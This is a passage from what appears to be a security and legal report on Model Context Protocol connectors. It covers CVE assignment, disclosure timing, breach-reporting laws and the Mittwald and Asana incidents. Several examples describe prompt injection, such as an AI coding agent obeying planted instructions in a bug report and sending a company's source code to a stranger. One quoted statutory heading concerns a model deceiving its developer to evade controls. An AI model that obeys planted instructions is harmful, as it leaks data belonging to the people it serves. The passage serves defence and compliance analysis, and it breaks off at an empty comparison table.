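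OX's best counterexample is Flowise, another program for building agents. Its developers did what Anthropic asks by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters, but OX got past the filter in one step by using an option of a permitted command. This shows that checking such input is hard, but it also counts against OX's proposal to block risky programs by default, since an ordinary, permitted program was enough. The manifest would have been a better defence. The dangerous mode would not have stopped anyone who switched it on, but developers would have known what they were doing, and they would have had to add only one line of code. Anthropic is probably right that most of these flaws are in the applications, and OX is right that the kits could have made them rarer with little effort.

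After OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to the security policy to use adapters with caution, especially those that start local programs. It did not change the kits' behaviour. Forkast's *MCP ships 40 CVEs into a protocol about to lock them in* reports that US government guidance from May and June 2026 treats this transport as a structural risk.

The large revision of July 2026 also left the burden on developers. Kale (2026), who builds agent systems for companies, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves enforcement from the protocol to the organisations and developers who use it. The internet company Akamai similarly found, in an analysis summarised in SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), that the revision removed some old risks but left developers to guard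 against new ones, such as attackers altering the state that clients now store between requests.

### Which products received a record

Because Anthropic classed the kits' behaviour as expected, the CVE records for the flaw went to the applications rather than the kits. Under customary CVE practice, a shared component gets one record if people can't use it safely; otherwise, each product that uses it unsafely gets its own.

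OX Security's table lists ten products with CVE numbers, including LiteLLM, Windsurf and GPT Researcher. Bisheng and Jaaz have the same number, so the table contains only nine different ones. OX marked three products as patched, six as only reported and one as carrying a warning. Neither the MCP kits nor LangChain's adapter is on the list. OX also considers Cursor, VS Code, Claude Code and Google's command-line agent vulnerable. Of the coding tools it names, only Windsurf appears in the table, and only Windsurf could be exploited without the user's approval.

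LiteLLM's notice is headed "Command Injection via Anthropic's MCP SDK", but the vulnerability record names LiteLLM. A developer who looks up the MCP SDK before building a new application will not find this problem, and may well repeat it. An operator counting the records will find nine or ten separate flaws, which OX considers a single flaw.

### One mistake, five separate fixes

The same mistake can also appear in many products that share no code. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent researcher, found the same type of flaw in MCP servers from Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five have fixed it.

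The flaw is server-side request forgery. An agent gives the server a web address, and the server fetches it without checking where the address leads. If an attacker can steer the agent, perhaps through a planted instruction, the server may fetch pages from an internal network that the attacker can't reach directly. Markdownify had the same problem.

Google's case went through the full procedure. Its server for connecting agents to databases has an advisory that credits Mohiuddin, a CVE record (CVE-2026-14540), a severity score of 8.0 and a fixed version. The account of JPMorgan's fix comes from Mohiuddin himself. JPMorgan had two tools that fetched content, one that checked the address against an approved list and one that fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched caller-supplied addresses, so the adaptation introduced the flaw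 and Amazon had nothing to fix.

Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no code in common would all produce it. The five fixes fit his prediction but are fairly weak evidence for it, because he was looking for this flaw, and a list of servers that had it doesn't show how many he tested without finding it. Request forgery was also common in web software long before MCP, and it accounts for only three of the 53 vulnerabilities in Shi and colleagues' sample. The fixes do show how slowly knowledge spreads when each server has its own owner. Each team learned of the mistake from a separate report, and Mohiuddin says that five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' benefit claims, still have open findings.

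### Five advisories that needed more than an update

On 20 October 2026, the MCP project published five advisories for its TypeScript kit. In this case, the maintainers accepted that the kit was at fault. Cornelißen (2026) explains the advisories for developers in *MCP-SDK* and warns that updating the kit is not enough to address three of them.

| CVE record | Flaw | Severity | What remains to be done after the update |
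|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-111770 | A server can send one client's results to another | High | Rewrite the server to keep clients apart |
| CVE-2026-111771 | A server accepts access tokens issued for other services | Medium | Switch on the new check |
| CVE-2026-111768 | A single request can exhaust the server's memory | High | Set a limit |
| CVE-2026-111769 | A client passes on keys and message contents when redirected to another site | Medium | Replace any keys that may have leaked |
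| CVE-2026-111767 | An experimental feature doesn't tie tasks to their session | High | Nothing |

The first of these flaws could cause a breach without an attacker. Clients number their requests from zero, so two lawyers' AI assistants will both send a request number 0. If the connector uses the same internal connection object for both, one lawyer may receive the other's appointments. Until the fix, the kit's instructions for four add-on packages showed this arrangement, so developers who followed them have probably copied the flaw. The updated kit blocks sharing of the object, which closes the leak but stops an affected server from working until somebody rewrites it. An operator who doesn't know why it stopped may be tempted to go back to the old version.

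For the second and third flaws, the update adds a protection but leaves it off by default, so an updated server keeps working but stays vulnerable. A scanner that only compares version numbers would pass the law firm's connector even though it still accepted the wrong tokens. Turning on the token check takes two changes, and a server with only the first rejects every request. That may be why the maintainers left the check off by default.

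The Model Context Protocol's security guidance already warned against accepting tokens meant for other services, so developers could have written the missing check themselves. The maintainers still gave the kit a CVE record for lacking it, whereas Anthropic had treated the missing check on commands as the developers' responsibility. The difference is defensible because checking a token's intended recipient is a standard part of the login system, while no standard test exists for a safe command. But it is a matter of judgement, and whoever makes it decides what the public record contains.

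### Bounties without advisories

A bounty is a payment to someone who reports a flaw. Some vendors have reportedly paid bounties for flaws in AI agents without publishing an advisory or requesting a CVE record. These accounts are hard to check because the finder and the vendor may be the only ones who know what happened, and the bounty programme's terms may forbid the finder from publishing.

A vendor can have a reasonable motive for not disclosing a vulnerability. If it has fixed a hosted service, customers have nothing to install, and a prompt injection may have no single faulty line of code or affected version to list in a vulnerability record. But if the vendor paid for the report, that is good evidence that it took the report seriously. Customers who aren't told can't search their logs for signs of the attack, and other vendors can't check their own products for the same weakness. Nondisclosure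 is much harder to justify if the product runs on customers' machines, because people who don't know about a flaw have less reason to update.

### Publishing early or late

Attackers reportedly began to exploit another flaw in Langflow within 20 hours of its disclosure, which is less time than most organisations need to install an update. An operator who updates once a week, on a day unrelated to the disclosure, would still be running the old version after 20 hours about seven times out of eight. This suggests that attackers can use the information in an advisory before most users have installed the fix.

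Flowise illustrates a different problem, because attackers exploited a flaw in it months after the developers had released a patch. A longer embargo would have done little for these victims, who had not installed the patch. They needed a clearer warning, or one from someone who would insist that they install it. LiteLLM falls in between, with a fix in April and known exploitation by June.

Delaying disclosure protects users while no fix exists and the flaw is still secret. It protects them much less once the fix is out, because attackers can compare the old code with the new, while users who haven't heard about the flaw see only a routine update. The calendar connector's author should therefore release the fix and the advisory on the same day. If the flaw is serious, the company can announce the date a few days ahead without describing the flaw, so the law firm has someone ready to install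 the update. The researcher can hold back working attack code for some weeks, though the Langflow case suggests this may not delay attacks by much.

A vendor that doesn't answer is the hardest case. Langflow's maintainers took 66 days to acknowledge OX's report, and at some point OX counted more than 915 installations reachable from the internet. Their operators could have taken them offline during those weeks if they had known about the vulnerability. When a vendor stays silent, the researcher does better to set a publication date, repeat it in every message, and then publish with instructions for protecting the server without a patch. Some attackers will read the instructions too, but operators will have a chance to act.

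## When the law requires a breach to be reported

An organisation that has had a breach often has to report it, whereas a researcher who finds a flaw can usually choose whether to. Laws in the EU and the United States set deadlines, some as short as 24 hours, for telling an authority, investors or the people whose data leaked. None of these laws mentions the Model Context Protocol, and the laws written specifically for AI matter least. Whether a law applies to a breach through a tool connector depends on what leaked and what kind of organisation held it.

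### Personal data: the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to, among other things, "unauthorised disclosure of, or access to, personal data". Most leaks from email, calendars or customer files meet this definition, including leaks with no attacker. In the earlier example of the planted invitation, the disclosure was unauthorised even though every call carried the lawyer's valid credential, because she never authorised anyone to send her week's appointments to a stranger.

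The controller is the organisation that decides what the data is for, here the law firm. It must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A processor, which handles data on a controller's behalf, has to tell only the controller. The controller must also keep an internal record of every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

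The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, advises that an organisation is aware of a breach once it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that an incident has compromised personal data. The eight days in which nobody noticed the Mittwald incident would therefore not count towards the 72 hours. A firm that finds its connector open to the internet, with no logs showing who called it, must investigate promptly, but it may never reach that degree of certainty, in which case the 72 hours would not begin.

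The European Commission wants to relax these duties. Its Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would extend the deadline from 72 to 96 hours and limit notices to higher-risk incidents, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The law firm McDermott explains in *EU Proposes Major GDPR and Data Act Reforms* that controllers would have to notify the authority only when the risk is high enough that they must also tell individuals. A firm that had leaked 13 appointment titles and judged the risk to be moderate would have to report the leak today, but not under the proposal. On 20 August 2026, the proposal was still waiting for a committee decision, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*, and the 72-hour rule remained binding.

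### Important services: NIS2

NIS2, an EU directive on the security of services that society depends on, mostly covers organisations with 50 or more employees in listed sectors such as energy, health, banking and cloud computing. They must report any "significant" incident, meaning one that has caused or could cause "severe operational disruption of the services or financial loss", or considerable damage to others. The incident need not involve personal data. Law firms are not in a listed sector, so the lawyer's employer has no duty under NIS2 to report the leaked calendar. A hospital using the same connector might have to report a leak if the damage was serious enough.

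A 2024 Commission regulation adds more precise tests for cloud providers and some other digital businesses. One is met when a suspected malicious act has compromised the confidentiality of data connected with a cloud service, however few customers are affected. Another is met when the incident could let someone take the provider's trade secrets. These tests are relevant to connectors because many companies offer them as software sold over the internet, which NIS2 generally treats as cloud computing.

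The Digital Omnibus would simplify reporting without changing these definitions. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus Regulations* describes a single entry point for reports under several EU laws. McDermott adds that a report of a severe incident under the Cyber Resilience Act would also count as a NIS2 notification if it included the required details.

### Software products: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates hardware and software products on the EU market. Most of it applies from December 2027, but the reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. According to the European Commission's guidance page *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the security of their products.

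A vulnerability is actively exploited when there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't meet this definition, even if the vulnerability has a high severity score. An incident is severe if it could weaken a product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions, or could put malicious code on users' systems.

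One part of vulnerability reporting is no longer voluntary. Attackers were exploiting a flaw in LiteLLM by June 2026, three months before the reporting duty began. If this happened now, the manufacturer of a commercial product would have to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks. It would also have to inform affected users. The report goes to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), which normally shares it with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. According to the European Commission, the team can delay sharing on security grounds in exceptional cases.

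A hosted connector is probably not a "product", and so is exempt, unless it is the remote part of something customers install. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is also exempt.

Open-source software stewards, organisations that support the development of free software meant for commercial use, do not yet have a duty to report exploited flaws. The CRA's article on stewards applies only from December 2027, and *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*, from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, says that stewards will use the platform "once applicable". ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) describes the stewards' duty beside that of manufacturers, so it is easy to misread the duty as already in force. The Linux Foundation, which houses the MCP project, looks like a steward. If it is one, the project does not yet have to report an exploited flaw in its software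 kits, but a company that builds a kit into a commercial product must report the flaw if attackers exploit it there.

### Investors: the SEC rule

The United States has no general federal law on breach reporting. To inform investors, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2023) adopted a rule that requires companies that report to it to disclose a material cybersecurity incident under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K within four business days. The period starts when the company decides that the incident is material (Weil, *SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosure Requirements Begin*), a decision it must make "without unreasonable delay".

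The definition of an incident is broad. It can include accidents, and it covers information systems "owned or used by" the company, so a breach at a supplier of connectors can also count. Materiality is harder to establish because it requires a "substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important". A leak of thirteen appointment titles from a large bank would rarely be material unless one of them revealed a planned merger.

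Form 8-K is public as soon as the company files it, but a search for Item 1.05 misses some incidents. NYU's *An Update on SEC Cybersecurity Reporting* found in December 2024 that many companies had described incidents under other items of the form, especially 7.01 and 8.01. Companies can also ask the US Attorney General for a delay, though only one had disclosed doing so by then.

On 10 April 2026, five trade associations representing banks asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05 or narrow it significantly, freewritings.law reports. SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asks for the same relief for foreign companies, which disclose on Form 6-K. Item 1.05 still applies. The SEC proposed changes to Regulation S-K, the wider body of disclosure rules, on 13 November, but Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026) shows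 that these concern executive pay.

### US state laws and the unfinished federal rule

All 50 US states require businesses to notify residents when certain personal information leaks, but their definitions are usually narrower than the GDPR's. California's law applies to "unauthorized acquisition" of computerised data. It defines personal information as a person's name together with an unencrypted item from a list, such as a social security number or medical information. A username or email address with its password also counts. A client's name and the time of a meeting don't meet this definition unless the meeting's title includes the client's diagnosis.

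Since January 2026, California has required businesses to notify residents of a breach within 30 days of discovering it, though they may take longer if police request a delay or if they need time to establish the breach's scope. If the breach affects more than 500 Californians, the business must also send a sample of its letter to the state's attorney general, who publishes it. New York adopted a 30-day limit in December 2024.

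The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has not yet finished the federal reporting rule for critical infrastructure required by the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) of 2022. PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* gives an estimate that the proposed rule would apply to 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors. The proposed rule would cover unauthorised access through a compromised cloud provider or software supplier, so a breach through a connector could qualify.

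CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for its final cyber reporting rule. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reported a new target, which the agency also missed. The final text went to the White House on 1 October 2026 and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, though other organisations may do so voluntarily.

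### The AI laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate "frontier developers", which train AI models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Neither the law firm nor the author of its connector is one. Even a developer that is covered must report only a "critical safety incident". The two laws define this in the same way, as a comparison of AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy, with the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* shows. There are four kinds:

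- someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and this results in death or bodily injury,
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage,
- developers lose control of a model, causing death or bodily injury,
- a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

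An ordinary connector breach falls under none of these headings. If thieves stole every access token a frontier developer held, and even the weights of its best model, the theft would qualify under the first heading only if somebody was hurt. Prompt injection doesn't fit the fourth, which covers a model deceiving its developer, because it involves an outsider deceiving the model.

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, following amendments the governor signed in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.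 The New York State Senate text requires every frontier developer to report but sets penalties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million.

The EU AI Act has a wider definition. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". Data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a leak of personal data could arguably meet that last condition.

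The duty in Article 73, however, applies only to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. A lawyer's calendar assistant is not high-risk, but a recruitment agent that leaked applicants' files through a connector might be. A 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, so the duty has little practical effect yet.

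Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The suggested deadline in the voluntary code of practice for these providers is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach related to the model. A leak from one customer's calendar would be unlikely to count as such a breach.

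### The duties side by side

| Law | Trigger | Party bound | Deadline | Recipient | Does the report become public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to authority | Personal data breach, unless a risk is unlikely | Controller | 72 hours after becoming aware | Data protection authority | Not normally |
| GDPR, notice to individuals | Breach likely to cause a high risk | Controller | Without undue delay | People affected | Only if a recipient publishes it, or the controller has to make a public announcement because individual notices are impractical |
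| NIS2 | Significant incident | Mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month later | National CSIRT or other authority | Not normally, though the authority can inform the public |
| CRA | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe incident | Manufacturer | Warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report 14 days after a fix is available (vulnerability) or within a month (incident) | National CSIRT and ENISA | No, but the manufacturer must inform affected users |
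| SEC rule | Material cybersecurity incident | Companies that report to the SEC | Four business days after the company finds it material | SEC | Yes |
| California breach law | Unauthorised acquisition of listed personal information | Business that owns the data | 30 days after discovery; attorney general 15 days after the letters | Residents; attorney general if more than 500 are affected | Sample letter, if more than 500 are affected |
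| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Substantial incident or ransom payment | Critical infrastructure organisations | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | CISA | No |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | California Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Only in anonymised yearly reports, from 2027 |
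| RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Frontier developer | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Office in New York's Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Only in anonymised yearly reports, from 2028 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 at the earliest) | Serious incident | Provider | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National market surveillance authority | Not normally |
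| AI Act, models with systemic risk | Serious incident | Provider | Without undue delay | AI Office | Not normally |

### A hosted connector leaks its customers' tokens

Suppose the software company from the earlier examples is in Dublin, has 60 employees and is privately owned. It now hosts the calendar connector for 400 business customers, who install nothing. On Monday at 9:00 it discovers that an intruder has copied the customers' access tokens and used one to read the calendar of a law firm in Amsterdam.

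The company is probably a cloud provider under NIS2, and a malicious act has compromised customers' data, so it must send the Irish authorities an early warning by Tuesday morning and a fuller notification by Thursday morning. Under the GDPR, it is the law firm's processor and must alert the firm without undue delay, which it does on Monday at 15:00. Under the privacy regulators' guidance, the firm counts as aware from that moment, so it has until Thursday afternoon to notify the Dutch data protection authority. The appointments show who has consulted a lawyer and why, so the risk to those clients is probably high and the firm should tell them too.

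Whether the other 399 customers must report the breach is less certain. If it is clear from the logs that nobody used their tokens before the company cancelled them, a risk to people may be unlikely, and each customer then only needs to record the breach internally. Without such logs, a customer would find it hard to justify not reporting it.

The tokens alone don't meet California's definition, because a token is neither a password nor a listed item. If the law firm does business in California and the intruder copied a Californian client's name and diagnosis, the firm must write to that client within 30 days. Any customer that is a publicly traded company must decide whether the incident is material to its own investors. None of the AI laws applies, and the CRA probably wouldn't apply unless the software company also sold the connector as an installable program and attackers had exploited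 the flaw in that version.

### A hobbyist's key is stolen

A student in Lisbon writes a weather server in her spare time and publishes the code for free. She runs a copy at home with a key to a paid weather service. A stranger exploits a flaw in the server, steals the key and runs up a €400 bill.

The law doesn't require the server's owner to report the theft of her weather service key. The theft exposed nobody else's data, and the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities anyway. NIS2 doesn't cover her either. The CRA's reporting duty applies to manufacturers, although NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) states that "All entities must now report". She isn't a manufacturer because she earns nothing from the server, and she can't be a steward because only an organisation can. The weather service's terms may require her to report the theft, but that would be a contractual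 duty.

She would still have no duty to report under these laws if the thief had taken the key she uses to publish new versions and used it to send malicious code to everyone who had installed the server. Any duty to report the resulting breaches would fall on the organisations that ran the server. A company that had built her server into a commercial product would have to report under the CRA if attackers exploited the flaw in that product. If the student began to charge for the server, she would probably become a manufacturer and face the 24-hour deadline.

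### An agent gives away source code

A privately owned games company in Lyon uses an AI agent to help its programmers. The agent reads a public bug report that contains planted instructions and sends the source code of an unreleased game to a stranger. The code contains no personal data and no keys.

This may be the most expensive of the three incidents, yet the company probably has nothing to report. The GDPR and the state breach laws protect personal data, not code. NIS2 doesn't cover games, and the company has no public investors to inform. The company is a manufacturer under the CRA, but losing the code doesn't by itself weaken the game's protection of players' data. If the code had included the key that proves updates are genuine, the company would have had to report the theft, because the thief could have used the key to send players malicious updates.

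The theft may involve personal data after all, because code repositories normally record the name and email address of whoever made each change. If the agent sent this history too, the company has a personal data breach, though the risk may be too low to require a report. The same theft from a cloud provider with 60 employees would trigger NIS2 because of the trade secrets, and a listed games company would have to consider whether investors would care about the loss.

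The company that makes the coding agent may have its own duty to report. If it sells the agent in the EU as installable software, it is a manufacturer under the CRA, which defines a vulnerability as "a weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A tendency to obey planted instructions seems to be a "susceptibility", even if no line of code is wrong. The vendor might reply that the user had approved the action, as some vendors did in the dispute over OX Security's findings. That reply would be weaker here because the definition doesn't depend on whether the user clicked "allow". But the games company has no legal duty to tell the vendor about the theft, and the vendor's 24-hour reporting deadline starts only when it finds out.

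## Telling customers and the public what happened

Most legally required reports go to an authority and stay there. Customers and the public depend on what the organisation tells them, and it usually has to decide what to say while it is still investigating. Two companies have had to do this after problems with their own MCP servers: the German web host Mittwald in November 2026, and Asana, an American maker of software for organising work, in June 2025.

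### What a useful notice contains

Customers need the dates of the first and last known access to know which part of their own logs to search. They need these dates quickly, because by the time they search, their logs may have expired, as could have happened to users of postmark-mcp. The organisation should also say how far back its own records go, since the "first known access" may only be the earliest still on record.

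If customers know how an organisation found a breach, they have some idea of whether it would notice the next one. *DomainFactory-Angriff*, an article by Cyberdine Systems, a competitor of the German web host DomainFactory, reports that someone got into DomainFactory's reseller portal around 29 October 2026. The company learned of the intrusion from law enforcement on 13 November. Customers can infer that DomainFactory's own monitoring had missed the intruder for about two weeks.

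Other operators mostly want to know what the flaw was and whose code contained it. MyCryptoCheckout (2026), a cryptocurrency payment service, named a Linux vulnerability, CVE-2026-31431, in its account of an attack on 1 May. The number lets other people who run Linux servers look up the flaw and check whether they have installed the fix.

A notice should list stolen credentials separately from stolen data, because a customer can replace a password but can't take back a copied email. At DomainFactory, the stolen data included credentials because the company had mistakenly recorded passwords in log files that the intruder took. DomainFactory said this affected a limited number of customers but gave no figure. A company should give a figure and specify whether it counts customers, accounts or people whose data was stolen, since one customer may have several accounts and each account may hold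 data about thousands of people.

Instructions should explain side effects as well as deadlines. DomainFactory told resellers to change the passwords for databases, mailboxes and file access by 22:00 on 20 November, after which it would reset any that had not been changed. Such a reset breaks a website that still has the old database password in its settings. Cyberdine warned that owners who found a database error on Saturday might mistake it for another attack.

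The last item is a list of what the organisation doesn't know yet, with a date for the next update. Without that list, readers can't tell whether the organisation looked for stolen mail and found none, or hasn't looked.

### Speaking early or waiting for findings

The computing centre of the University of Halle quickly disclosed that attackers had taken over several of its blogs. According to ITZ Uni Halle's *Security Vulnerabilities in WordPress* (2026), staff discovered the attacks at about 9:00 on 21 July and published the notice the same day. They said they had taken the affected systems offline but didn't yet know which data the attackers had reached, and they promised to contact affected users by 24 July.

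Customers of the web host Ionos waited longer. Löw (2026) reported in *Unbefugter Zugriff* on 2 December that the company's VPN gateways, Kubernetes service and cloud servers had been failing for days before it confirmed a security incident. Some customers may have spent those days looking for faults in their own systems. Ionos may not have known the cause for much of that time, so the delay doesn't prove that it withheld anything. DomainFactory is a clearer case because its public status page had shown a problem with the reseller portal since 13 November, the day of the tip from law enforcement, but did not mention a security incident.

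A company has good reasons to wait before announcing an incident. The first count of victims is often wrong, and people go on repeating it after the company has corrected it. A notice can also warn an intruder who is still in the company's systems. If customers change their passwords before the company has shut the intruder out, the intruder may collect the new ones.

But these reasons don't apply equally to every item on the list. The organisation often knows within a day or two which credentials customers must replace, while finding the cause and the full count can take weeks. It makes sense to publish the instructions as soon as the intruder is out, or earlier if customers can stop ongoing harm, and to publish the findings separately. The promised date matters because outsiders can check whether the organisation met it.

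### Mittwald: what happened

Mittwald hosts websites, mainly for web agencies, which manage them through a control panel called mStudio. Mittwald offered an MCP server so that customers' AI assistants could manage the sites too. To act for a customer, the server held a session token, the proof of identity a service issues after login. Anyone with the token can act as that customer without a password or second factor.

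*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) retells Mittwald's own day-by-day timeline. The attacker first tested a flaw in the MCP server on 21 October 2026, while hosting companies were busy with an unrelated emergency in the programming language PHP. From 23 October he behaved like an ordinary customer while registering test accounts and trying simple injection attacks. On 27 October he registered another account and used the flaw five minutes later to read customers' tokens.

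Mittwald noticed unusual behaviour on 4 November, traced it to the MCP server and switched the server off. The next day it blocked the projects that showed traces of the attacker, disabled mStudio logins and SSH (remote command-line access), called in outside forensic experts and informed the authorities. By 6 November it had examined 56 compromised projects and found no others. It reopened mStudio and SSH on 7 November, and its managing director, Robert Meyer, described the attack on the company blog the same day.

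Some information had reached the public before that blog post. Cyberdine Systems' *Mittwald gehackt*, dated 6 November, cites Mittwald for the main dates, the theft of the tokens and the lockdown.

| Date (2026) | Channel | What Mittwald disclosed | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 6 November | Information that Cyberdine cites | Access on 27 October, discovery on 4 November, theft of tokens but not passwords | How many projects, if Cyberdine's account is complete |
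| 7 November | Company blog | Timeline from 21 October, 56 projects, suspected use of AI | The flaw, whose code it was in, the number of customers |
| By 9 November | List of questions and answers | Who was affected and what they should do | What the attacker took from each project, which Mittwald told those customers individually |
| 12 November | Status page and a statement to the news site heise | A second attack, through a flaw in the company website | What that flaw was |
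| 13 November | Status page | Services restored, a postmortem promised | The detailed findings on both attacks |

Each notice added to the earlier ones, and Mittwald doesn't appear to have retracted anything. The second attack came in the night before 12 November. According to the summary of the status page by Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, the company attributed it to the same attackers, though it has published no evidence for the link. As a precaution, Mittwald took its website offline and again shut down mStudio, the customer centre and SSH. It said nobody had taken over or defaced the site and that it had found no access to internal systems. If so, its finding of 6 November that the attacker was no longer active may have been correct at the time.

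The second attack forced Mittwald to take down the website that held its blog post and its questions and answers, so customers presumably couldn't read the instructions for the first breach until the site returned on the afternoon of 13 November. The status page had a separate address and stayed up. A company should keep its incident notices somewhere that doesn't depend on the systems under attack.

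### Mittwald: what remains open

Mittwald has not said what the flaw in its MCP server was. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reported that it was unclear whether the flaw was in the company's own code or in open-source MCP libraries. If it was in a library, every other company using that library needs to know. The MCP project had published its five advisories for the TypeScript kit on 20 October, the day before the attacker's first test, and one of the flaws they described could send one client's results to another. Cornelißen notes that the five flaws concern connections over HTTP, the kind a hosted service like Mittwald's uses. But nobody has published evidence that any of them was involved, and the dates may be a coincidence.

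Mittwald may have had a good reason for its silence. If the flaw was in someone else's code and had no fix yet, naming it would have put other operators at risk. The company could still have said that it had reported a flaw to a library's maintainers, or that the flaw was in its own code.

The evidence for AI use is weak. Meyer based the claim on the speed in the logs, where "only seconds passed" between steps that would take a person much longer, but a conventional script is just as fast. Martin asked Mittwald how it had told AI from a script and got no immediate reply. Cornelißen later reported this as Mittwald being unable to distinguish them clearly, which goes further than Martin's report. The five minutes between registration and attack on 27 October are also weak evidence, because the attacker had had six days to prepare.

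Better evidence would be a log showing that the attacker hit an unexpected error and, a few seconds later, sent a sensible new request that nobody could have written in advance. Mittwald may have such a log. An AI attacker is plausible in late 2026, but a company looks less careless if its attacker was unusually capable, so the claim needs more support than Mittwald has given it.

The figure of 56 is more certain, but it is a count of projects, not customers. One agency may have dozens of projects, and each stolen token gave access to every project its owner could reach. Several customers may also share a project, so a headline with "56 customers" could be too high or too low. Mittwald hasn't published how many tokens the attacker read or how many customers own the 56 projects.

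The published timeline also leaves a smaller gap about when the exposure began and ended. Mittwald treats all data from 27 October onward as compromised and told anyone who had used the MCP server after that date to assume that the attacker had their token. This rule is clear and cautious, but the attacker had first tested the flaw six days earlier, and the timeline doesn't explain how Mittwald knows that the test returned nothing. Switching off the MCP server on 4 November did not by itself disable tokens that the attacker had already copied, and the timeline doesn't show when one was last used.

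The instructions to customers were the best part of the notice. Mittwald had already cancelled the tokens and blocked customers' API keys. It asked customers to change their mStudio password, turn on two-factor authentication, delete any keys or SSH users they didn't recognise, replace credentials for outside services stored in their projects, and tell everyone else who used those projects. It also gave agencies a template for writing to their own clients, many of whom may never have heard of Mittwald. The password change was first on the list but does little about this theft, since the attacker had no passwords. Deleting unknown SSH users matters more, because any that the attacker created would still work after Mittwald had cancelled the tokens.

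A short warning on 4 November, rather than waiting until 7 November, would have been useful to customers who had stored the password of an outside mail or payment service in a project, because they could have changed it sooner. Customers couldn't have checked their keys in mStudio on 5 or 6 November, because Mittwald had disabled the login.

Meyer promised a detailed account for the following week. On 13 November, at the end of that week, Cornelißen reported that it had not yet appeared. The second attack is a reasonable excuse for a delay, and the account may have been published since.

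### Asana's exposure in June 2025

Asana released its MCP server on 1 May 2025. On 4 June it identified a bug that could show one organisation's data to MCP users in another. The bug could expose only data that the connector's user had permission to see, including tasks, comments and files. Nobody had attacked the server. Asana took it offline for nearly two weeks and restored it on 17 June.

Asana wrote to affected customers. The public learned of the problem in mid-June from UpGuard, a company that assesses suppliers' security, and then from news sites including BleepingComputer and The Register. Asana told journalists that the bug had affected about 1,000 customers.

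That number could mean the customers whose data reached somebody else, or everyone who used the server while the bug was there. Asana described the exposure as potential. A recipient might not notice a leak, because an AI assistant can mix a stranger's task into a summary without showing where it came from. Asana might have been able to tell from its logs which answers went to the wrong organisation, but the public never learned whether it did. On the ladder of evidence, this was an exposure and probably a breach.

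Asana's delay did less harm than the same delay would have done at Mittwald. Asana had no intruder to keep out, the faulty server was off, and customers had no stolen credentials to replace. But another company's data may have remained in AI conversations and reports during the delay, becoming harder to find and delete each day. Customers with a legal duty to report the leak also needed the facts from Asana before they could assess it.

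### How the two notices compare

In the table, a clear answer scores two points, a partial answer one and a missing answer none. The scores cover what Mittwald had made public by 13 November 2026 and what the public had learned about Asana by the end of June 2025, including from journalists.

| Item | Mittwald | Asana |
|---|---|---|
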